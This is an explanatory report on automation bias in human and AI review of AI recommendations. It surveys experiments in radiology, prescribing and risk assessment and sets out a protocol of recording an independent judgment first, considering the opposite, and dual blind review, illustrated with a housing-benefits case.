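# Review protocols for human and AI decision reviewers: judging first, considering the opposite, and dual blind review

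## Why a recommendation sways the person who reviews it

Organisations increasingly have an AI system recommend a decision and a reviewer check the recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist checks the findings that software has marked on a scan, or a loan officer checks a credit score. The reviewer is usually a person but sometimes a second AI model, and seeing an answer first can mislead a model too. The check is useful only if the reviewer notices bad recommendations. Experiments since the early 1990s show that reviewers often miss them, partly because seeing the recommended answer changes how they look at the case.

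Suppose a benefits office uses a model to screen applications for housing support, and an official reviews every refusal the model recommends. In one forty-page file, the model recommends refusal because the applicant has savings of 14,000 euros and the limit is 10,000. A letter on page 31 shows that 6,000 of those euros are a back payment from an earlier benefit, which the office's rules do not count. The applicant's countable savings are therefore 8,000 euros, and the official has the evidence that the refusal is wrong.

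### Two errors, and two ways to misjudge a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe two errors that result. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong prompt without verifying it, as when the official sees the savings figure and upholds the refusal. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because no prompt came. The official would make this error if the office had never sent the applicant the request for documents that its rules require before any refusal, and the official overlooked this because the model flagged only the savings.

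*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the classic case of a commission error, in which people follow wrong advice. In a 1992 simulator experiment, an automated checklist wrongly advised crews with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) found both commission errors and omission errors, in which people miss problems the system fails to flag, among 120 final-year medical students prescribing drugs in a simulated system. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give an alert, the students missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no alert system.

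Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes. A reviewer over-relies by accepting a wrong recommendation and under-relies by rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that overall accuracy can hide the difference. In an invented example, two officials review the same 100 recommended refusals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The first official accepts all of them, which gives 90 correct decisions and 10 cases of over-reliance. The second rejects 12, six rightly and six wrongly, which also gives 90 correct decisions but with four cases of over-reliance and six of under-reliance.

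A reviewer can rely too heavily on a recommendation without being biased. Jovchevski and colleagues call this automation bias only when there was contrary evidence that the reviewer could have recognised with proper effort and the expertise the job assumes. If the letter about the back payment had never reached the file, the official would have over-relied on the recommendation without bias. The definition also excludes errors that an unreasonable workload forces on people. This distinction matters in practice because no review protocol can help a reviewer find evidence that is not in the file, or make up for having only forty seconds to read it.

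### What wrong suggestions did to radiologists

The best-known demonstration with AI advice comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for assessing breast images and helping doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the sizes of the experience groups and reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice.

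| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages compare mammograms that carried a correct AI suggestion with mammograms that carried a wrong one, not reading with AI and reading without it. Each drop in accuracy therefore combines the gain from good advice with the harm from bad advice. If a radiologist would have graded 60% of mammograms correctly alone (an invented figure), correct suggestions would raise that by 20 points and wrong ones would lower it by 40.

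Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists further limits: no real AI system produced the suggestions, the readings had no consequences for any patient, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. A real system would mislead people less often, but they might follow its errors more readily, because users who perceive a system as highly reliable often stop evaluating its output critically, as Romeo and Conti note.

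A later experiment used real software, included unaided reading, and found a different result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on twenty scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detection program and once without. The program raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. Without the program, the three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings; with it, they did so in 7. The three most experienced radiologists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. The program also helped the least experienced radiologists find true aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

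Three readers are weak evidence for any claim about experts, and Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested AI misses with ten British screening readers whose median experience was 14 years. The readers graded 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI prompts. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they improved, correctly clearing 39%, up from 21% unaided.

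Experience may therefore protect against a wrong flag but much less against a missing one. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In the benefits office, an experienced reviewer might throw out the refusal over the back payment but still fail to notice that nobody sent the request for documents.

Even the protection that experience gives against wrong advice is uncertain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. The two most experienced readers still followed the AI in 30% of the altered cases when they saw its grade first. The difference from the aneurysm study may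 arise because an error of one category is harder to spot than a mark on a normal blood vessel, but each study had only two or three experts, so it may also be due to chance.

### Three explanations

An official who upholds the wrong refusal may have done so for quite different reasons.

One is anchoring, in which the first value or verdict a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. The official reads all forty pages, including the letter, but she starts from "refuse" and sees the back payment as a technicality. This can happen even if she doesn't think highly of the model. A human verdict can equally be the anchor. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes radiologists who stay fixed on an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information, often because they rely on an earlier report, their own or a colleague's.

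The reviewer may also never reach page 31, because the recommendation comes with a reason, the savings figure checks out, and she opens the next file. On this account, people save effort by relying on the automated cue instead of searching. Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 per second against 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib's team attributing the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. The change in gaze is very small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, and every reader did the AI round second, so the eye movements support the explanation but don't prove it.

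A simulation without images offers an indirect comparison. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right management in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. Advanced residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%, and it remained stable even when the AI underestimated the risk in malignant cases. The written cases described the findings explicitly, so residents had no lesion to overlook. That may be why false reassurance harmed the advanced residents' decisions much less than those of Taib's experienced readers.

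The remaining explanation is deference. The official finds the letter and realises the refusal is wrong, but upholds it because she believes the model is the better judge. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and call failing to look weak automation bias. Their main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment in favour of the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times.

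Those 29 improvements show that deferring can be sensible. The objection is that an expert with good reason to doubt her own estimate acts rationally when she follows a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that what matters is whether her trust matches what the system can do in the case at hand, regardless of how confident she is. Their example is a loan officer who follows a system's score on a gig worker despite knowing that the system learned from data with few gig workers in it. Similarly, if the benefits official knows that the model uses account totals but not correspondence, she has no grounds to defer to it about a letter.

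Studies disagree on whether people defer more to AI advice than to human advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants first judged whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% risked cooperating without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as an AI's or an expert's. And in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a human. A human assessor's draft decision deserves the same precautions as a model's.

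Pesapane's experiment helps separate the explanations because it varied when radiologists saw the AI's grade. When they saw it before deciding, they followed the altered grade in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after a first reading, they abandoned a correct grade for the wrong one in 33.9%. Deference seems a better name for this second result than anchoring, the researchers' term, because the radiologists had already studied the image and reached their own verdict. If anchoring and skipped search explained the whole effect, showing the grade later should have helped far more than it did.

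In practice, recommendations sway reviewers for a mix of reasons. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) explained why they changed a grade after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it over their first judgment. When their confidence changed but the grade did not, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

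Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to follow a recommendation, even without bias. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An official who must justify rejecting a recommendation, but not accepting one, faces similar pressure. A low override rate does not show whether bias or fear of blame caused it.

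### The protocol

The usual order of work is advice-first review, in which the reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a judgment. It leaves room for anchoring, skipped search and deference alike. The alternative has five steps:

1. Record: the official reads the file and writes down her own decision before seeing the recommendation (independent-first assessment), which removes the anchor and makes her search.
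2. Reveal: she sees the recommendation and may revise, but her first decision stays on record, so that any deference leaves a trace.
3. Argue against: before settling, she writes down why the recommendation may be wrong (consider the opposite), a step aimed at deference that also sends her back to evidence she skipped.
4. Second blind review: another official judges the same file and sees neither the recommendation nor the first official's verdict until his own is on record (dual blind review), so he has nothing to anchor on or defer to.
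5. Reconcile: a rule fixed in advance turns two verdicts into one decision, through discussion, a third reviewer as tie-breaker or escalation, so that one reviewer's deference cannot settle a disputed case.

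## Recording a judgment before the recommendation is shown

The protocol begins with reviewers recording their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Researchers who study advice have long used this sequence, which they call the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI advice and decided again.

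An office can copy the sequence, but its files are longer than laboratory profiles, and its software may show the recommendation in several places.

### The procedure and the form

The official receives the whole file, the eligibility rules and a neutral question, such as "Does this applicant qualify for housing support?" Asking "Should this refusal stand?" would reveal the recommendation. The office withholds the recommendation, the model's reasons and any score or confidence figure. It also withholds notes by colleagues who have seen this material.

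She then writes down her verdict, her confidence in it and the evidence that decided it, with page numbers. The verdict should use the same options as the model's for easy comparison, plus "cannot decide" for files that don't settle the matter. Her confidence rating helps explain any later disagreement with the recommendation, since a disagreement suggests a real dispute if she rated her confidence 6 but may only mean that the file was hard if she rated it 2. The page numbers let someone else check her reasoning. None of the experiments described below required participants to cite evidence, so the case for asking for it rests on common sense.

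The entry locks when she submits it, and the recommendation appears only after that. From then on she can add a second entry but cannot edit the first. If the office locked entries at the end of the day instead, she could quietly bring hers into line with the model's. For the running example, the completed form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the applicant qualify for housing support? |
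| Pages read | 1–40 |
| Verdict | Qualifies |
| Confidence (1–7) | 6 |
| Deciding evidence | Accounts hold 14,000 euros (p. 12). Of this, 6,000 is a back payment from an earlier benefit (letter, p. 31), which the rules do not count. Countable savings: 8,000. Limit: 10,000. |
| Other conditions | Income and residence both met (pp. 4–9) |
| Steps required before any refusal | Request for documents: none in the file |
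| Opened | 10:14 |
| Locked | 10:41 |
| Recommendation displayed | 10:42 |

An official who works this way doesn't know that the dispute is about savings, so she has to go through every condition. That takes longer than checking one figure, but the extra reading is how she finds the letter. The line about required steps guards against errors of omission, since nothing else on the form would remind her to look for a missing request. Every form needs the same lines. If the office added a savings line only when the model objected to the savings, the official could guess the objection from the form.

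### Leaks

Hiding the field that contains the recommendation is not enough, because other parts of the screen can give it away.

| Leak | How it could happen in the housing case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Queue order | Likely refusals sit at the top of the list | Sort by date of arrival or at random |
| Colour flags | A red marker appears beside the applicant's name | Turn flags off until the entry locks |
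| Highlighted passages | The account total on page 12 is yellow and the letter on page 31 is not | Show a clean copy of the file |
| Pre-filled fields | "Countable savings" already contains 14,000 | Start with empty fields |
| AI-written summary | The first line reads "savings above the limit" | Withhold the summary until the entry locks |

The benefits office also reveals the recommendation by sending officials only the cases in which the model recommends refusal. An official knows the recommendation as soon as she receives a file, and none of these remedies would prevent that. To hide the recommendation, the office would have to mix in a good number of files that the model recommends approving.

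Of all the things that can reveal the AI's recommendation early, summaries and highlights are the hardest to remove, because they save time on a forty-page file. Taking out the verdict and leaving only neutral-looking reasons may not hide it. In an experiment by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), reported in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, and some saw the AI's reason without its choice. One such reason was that pilates supports flexibility goals. Only one set included pilates, so the reason revealed the AI's choice. The researchers wanted to make people think and were not trying to conceal the answer, but a reviewer who must judge independently should not see a reason like that.

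### Full withholding, advice on request and forced delay

The strictest way to withhold a recommendation is to require the official to record a full judgment first. An office could instead show the recommendation only when she asks for it, or after a fixed delay. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three methods in *To Trust or to Think*. They called them cognitive forcing functions, meaning measures that interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors already use other cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

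The 199 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, its list of the meal's ingredients left out the right one, much as a summary of the housing file might leave out the letter.

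In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they answered first and could then revise, or clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some participants answered questions with no AI. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
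|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding the suggestion back therefore cut over-reliance by a quarter. But participants still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Total accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on questions the AI got right, which cancelled most of the gain. On a stricter measure, which also counted the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

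Buçinca and her co-authors found no significant difference among the three ways of withholding the recommendation, but each design had too few participants to show that they work equally well. In an earlier experiment that they cite, by Green and Chen in 2019, people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation after making an unaided decision than when they saw it immediately.

A review office also has a practical reason to prefer the full first judgment, since neither alternative records what the official thought before she saw the recommendation. Another drawback of advice on request is that its use depends on temperament. In the exercise experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were more than twice as eager to open optional advice as people who don't.

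Need for cognition also mattered in the meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, participants high in this trait got both ingredients right 2% of the time with immediate suggestions and 11% with withheld ones. For the other participants, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard, and that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence is mixed, though, because on the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove, the two groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

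Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped them. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did with it when the AI was wrong. Their desire to use the system fell only slightly on average, from 3.78 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the fall was significant only among those high in need for cognition. If an office introduces this step, the reviewers who gain most from it may also be the ones who complain.

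### Later experiments

The 2021 results are early evidence from a low-stakes task, and later work has been less favourable to simply withholding the recommendation. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. Their AI was right 92.5% of the time, which made it much more accurate than the AI in the meal experiment.

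In one experiment, 80 participants could call up the AI's verdict and did so in 27% of cases. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the verdict appeared immediately. They did slightly worse where the AI was right and somewhat better where it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant.

In another study, 86 participants first decided alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% when the verdict appeared immediately, again not a significant difference. Surprisingly, deciding first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. In 26% of the cases the AI got wrong, participants made the same mistake on their own. The software then showed them nothing, and because they knew the rule, they could infer that the AI agreed. Withholding a recommendation does not help reviewers catch an error that they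 and the model make independently.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice or giving it selectively can reduce over-reliance, but also makes people reject correct advice more often. This matches the meal experiment. A natural response is to withhold advice only when it would do harm, which Buçinca and Gajos have since tried in the exercise study. Harvard's engineering school reports that the work is now published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* and names Malaya as a co-author.

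Their software learned from 142 people who had each answered 24 questions with varying kinds of help. It sorted the situations into 64 types, according to the subject of the question, the person's knowledge and need for cognition, and whether the AI was right. For each type, it worked out which of four options had led to the most correct answers: no help, the reason alone, the recommendation with its reason, or help on request. Each combination of type and option had only about 13 answers on average, but in two new experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who received this tailored help decided more accurately than people who saw a recommendation and a reason every time.

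A major limitation is that the software knew in each case whether the AI's recommendation was wrong. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the software learned to use this information and tended to offer no help when the AI was wrong and to show the recommendation when the AI was right. An office that knew which recommendations were wrong would not need reviewers. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic and intend it to stand in for the AI's own uncertainty. But a model can be certain and wrong. Nothing about an account total of 14,000 euros would make the housing model uncertain, so software that relied on the model's uncertainty would show the official the wrong refusal.

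Other researchers have proposed different triggers. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), the software estimates how likely a person is to accept a piece of advice and what the team stands to lose as a result. If it offers no advice, the person's own judgment becomes the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose adapting to the user's level of trust, for example by slowing the interaction down when trust is too high. Selective advice could itself become a leak, because a reviewer who notices when the software gives no advice may start to infer something from its absence. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision*, found signs that people use AI help differently depending on which kinds they have seen before, which is some evidence that they adapt in this way.

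For now, a review office is safer with a fixed rule that withholds the recommendation in every case that gets this kind of review and always reveals it once the entry has locked.

### More time with the recommendation in view

Offices that cannot hide the recommendation, perhaps because it arrives in the same document as the evidence, might give reviewers more time instead. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2022) tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass a course while an AI prediction stayed on the screen. The researchers said that the AI was 85% accurate, but they had reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers took this as evidence that more time helps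 people move away from an anchor.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, gave some groups extra time only when the AI had low confidence. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one that worked without AI. The extra time did help when the AI had low confidence and was wrong. In those cases, participants who had 25 seconds and knew that the AI's confidence was low were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that saw predictions. Participants without AI were right 61.8% of the time in the same cases.

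Participants who received the extra time without any explanation also became more likely to reject the AI's confident predictions, many of which were right. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI look worse than it was.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to the claim about anchoring because the experiment recorded only whether people disagreed with the AI. They may have started from its answer and moved away as time allowed, or they may have deferred to it unless they found a clear reason not to. More time would produce more disagreement in either case, so the result doesn't show which they did. Collins adds that following the AI was reasonable, because participants had been told it was 85% accurate and had seen it perform that well in training.

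The objection is sound, and it points to an advantage of the locked entry. Rastogi's participants decided once, with the prediction in view, so nobody can tell what they would have thought without it. If an official writes "qualifies", sees that the model recommends "refuse" and changes her verdict, the record shows that she did not start from the model's answer.

Collins also notes that whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions in the second experiment made them follow fewer right ones too. Suppose the model recommends 100 refusals, 90 right and 10 wrong, and officials over-rely at the rates in the meal experiment. Withholding the recommendation would reduce the number of wrong refusals they uphold from 6.4 to 4.8, or 1.6 fewer. If it also led them to overturn two more of the 90 right refusals, total accuracy would fall. The office should consider this possible loss of accuracy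 before adopting the step, but it might still want the step because wrongly refusing someone help with housing can do more harm than wrongly granting it.

Collins believes more broadly that people usually give AI advice too little weight, and cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. In those studies, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This doesn't prove that people give the advice too little weight, because a team can do worse by accepting bad advice as well as by rejecting good advice.

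### Empty entries

The step does nothing if the official fills in the form without judging the case, most simply by guessing. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because, on more than 55% of the questions, these recruits had chosen to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. None of the 49 had answered any question correctly. Officials have more at stake than online workers earning $2.50, but they also have a queue to clear and know that the model's answer is one click away. Having to cite pages makes guessing harder, because a guess needs a plausible reference.

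A forced delay is even easier to sit through without thinking. Rastogi's participants had to wait until the time ran out before moving on, but only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of it.

Default entries cause a similar problem. If the form opens with "does not qualify" and a confidence of 4 already selected, a busy official can submit it unchanged, and the office will count that as an independent judgment. Leaving the fields blank prevents this. An official may also see the recommendation early by opening it in another window or asking a colleague who has seen it. The software should therefore block access to the recommendation everywhere until the entry locks, and the office can later use logs to help identify anyone who got around the block.

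Officials who know the model well can make empty entries that are harder to spot. After a few hundred files, an official may have learned that the model recommends refusal whenever the account total exceeds 10,000 euros. She can then record the recommendation she expects instead of her own judgment, particularly if her manager treats disagreement with the model as a mistake. Her entry will look independent but repeat the model's errors. Managers can reduce the temptation by not scoring first judgments on how often they match the recommendation.

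Even an honest first judgment is of little use if the reviewer cannot decide the case correctly without help. In Rastogi's second experiment, people working alone were right in only 29.8% of the cases where the AI was confident and wrong. There were only two possible answers, so whenever they were wrong in these cases, they gave the same answer as the AI. Recording their judgments first would therefore have exposed few of its confident errors.

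Weak reviewers also often disagree with the model when it is right. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, there are two possible verdicts, and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's. If she is right 60% of the time on her own, she will disagree with the model on 84 of every 200 files and be right in 12 of those. If she is right 85% of the time, she will disagree on 44 files and be right in 17. The stronger reviewer catches more of the model's errors while disagreeing about half as often.

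Before adopting this step, an office can test how well its officials judge on their own by giving them settled cases without recommendations. Those who do poorly need training or easier cases before their initial judgments can serve as a check on the model.

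## Revealing the recommendation and revising the judgment

An official may record "qualifies" and then see that the model recommends refusal. Before that happens, the office should have decided whether she may change her verdict, what she must write if she changes or keeps it, and which verdict counts.

If revising is too easy, the reviewer may abandon a correct verdict as soon as she sees that the model's recommendation differs. If it is too hard, or if she has become attached to what she wrote, the office loses the benefit of correct recommendations. Experiments have found both problems.

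### Abandoning a correct judgment

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested how wrong advice affects people who have already judged a case. They based their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the estimate first, then confirm or modify it, and they disagree with it 3.2% of the time.

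In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability that each was guilty as high, medium or low. The statements in each case all pointed the same way, so there was a right answer. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, correctly for the first two and incorrectly for the third. About half the participants gave their own rating, then saw the AI's and confirmed or modified it. The others took the same two steps in reverse order.

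| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own rating, with the AI's off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: after confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own rating, correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Before seeing the wrong rating, the judge-first group did far better than people who had already seen it. After seeing it, they lost most of that lead, and the remaining nine-point difference was not significant. The bottom row compares people who had not yet seen correct advice with people who had, so it mainly shows how much the advice helped. An office that made the first judgment final would lose that benefit.

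Few people switched to the AI's wrong rating. Among the 74 who judged first, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32, but only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. The other 32 chose "medium", which the researchers counted as wrong, though some of them may have chosen it the first time too. The drop still suggests that wrong advice often made people doubt a correct judgment without persuading them of the opposite one. In the benefits office, this would be like changing from "qualifies" to "cannot decide". That change can look like harmless caution, so the office should treat it as a change of verdict and ask for the same justification as for any other.

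For the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous statements and recruited 260 Spanish speakers, who judged nine cases and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong about three of the nine. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not seen its rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Once both groups could see the wrong ratings, they were again about equally accurate, with 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others getting all three cases right. The large difference that correct advice had made in the first experiment did not appear in this one.

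The wording of the choice may have contributed to these losses. After giving their own rating, people had to confirm or modify the AI's, which made the AI's rating the starting point again. An office could instead ask, "Do you want to keep or change your verdict?" The researchers did not compare the two wordings, but the second would be easy to try.

A study of people trained for the task found a smaller loss. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 94 student and qualified radiographers look for injuries and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands before showing them an AI's feedback. The AI gave the right diagnosis for only 12 of the 21 examinations. After they saw its feedback, the participants' accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5% where the AI was wrong and rose from 49.2% to 62.6% where it was right. Students said the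 AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers, so inexperienced officials may need more protection at this step.

### Holding on to a first judgment

Specialists can be much less likely to change their judgments after seeing a recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional findings before revealing the AI's assessment, and could then revise them.

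Those eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Where they had initially disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time. As a result, they agreed with the AI less than their colleagues did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The clearest comparison comes from the findings on which experts are least likely to disagree, because there the researchers could be most confident of the right answer:

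| Correct answers | AI shown at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, the radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start were right 91% of the time and those who judged first were right 90% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right 94% of the time.

Some of this resistance was reasonable. Only 52% of the findings that the AI flagged were present according to the reference answers, which a panel of radiologists had set, so a flag alone was weak evidence. But the radiologists who judged first also sought less help when they disagreed with the AI. Radiologists in both groups could mark any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. When those who judged first reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they marked it for a second opinion 6% of the time, compared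 with 11% in the other group. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates are rough, because the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Even so, an office should not rely on the official to request a second reviewer, because writing down a verdict may make her less likely to think she needs one.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists disliked reopening a task they had just finished. They cite earlier research showing that people are reluctant to reverse decisions and regret it more when they do, even if the reversal improves the outcome. Those who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also felt more strongly that it slowed them down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

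Similarly, in *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers who had already read other users' reviews often did not change their opinions after seeing an AI summary.

Confidence also makes a first judgment harder to shift. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which one of 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the AI was right. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* showed the same pattern, changing their grade in about a quarter of the readings where their confidence had been 1 or 2 out of 5 but only 3.6% of those where it had been 5.

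Dismissing the recommendation because of high confidence is sensible only if confident reviewers are usually right, which an office can check from its own settled cases. If verdicts with a confidence of 6 are wrong as often as those with a confidence of 3, a high rating is no reason to dismiss the recommendation.

### What judging first does to accuracy overall

The best result for judging first comes from Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which Buçinca and colleagues cite. One group of 1,156 online workers estimated the probability that defendants released before trial would be arrested again or miss their court date. Another group of 732 estimated the probability that borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant assessed 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

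The score for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30% for a borrower who repaid the loan therefore scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The average scores were:

| | Release before trial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the algorithm's estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
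| People who judged first: initial estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who judged first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who judged first did better than every other group, including groups that received an explanation of the estimate or learned the outcome after each case. Their advantage over people who saw the estimate right away was statistically significant in both tasks, but very small.

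Much of the improvement over working without the algorithm already appeared in participants' initial estimates. In the loans task, these estimates accounted for 0.042 of the total gain of 0.056, and seeing the algorithm's estimate for the case at hand added the other 0.014. Green and Chen think the initial estimates improved because participants had learned from seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases. This learning could also make first judgments less independent, because reviewers may pick up the algorithm's tendencies along with its strengths.

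Judging first also reduced a racial disparity. When the algorithm gave a higher risk than people would have given on their own, it raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the algorithm and 1 means adopting its estimate, the racial difference in its influence was 0.38 when participants saw the estimate at once and 0.07 when they judged first. But people who judged first did not rely more on the algorithm's good estimates than on its poor ones, and in the loans task the more confident participants who judged first did slightly worse.

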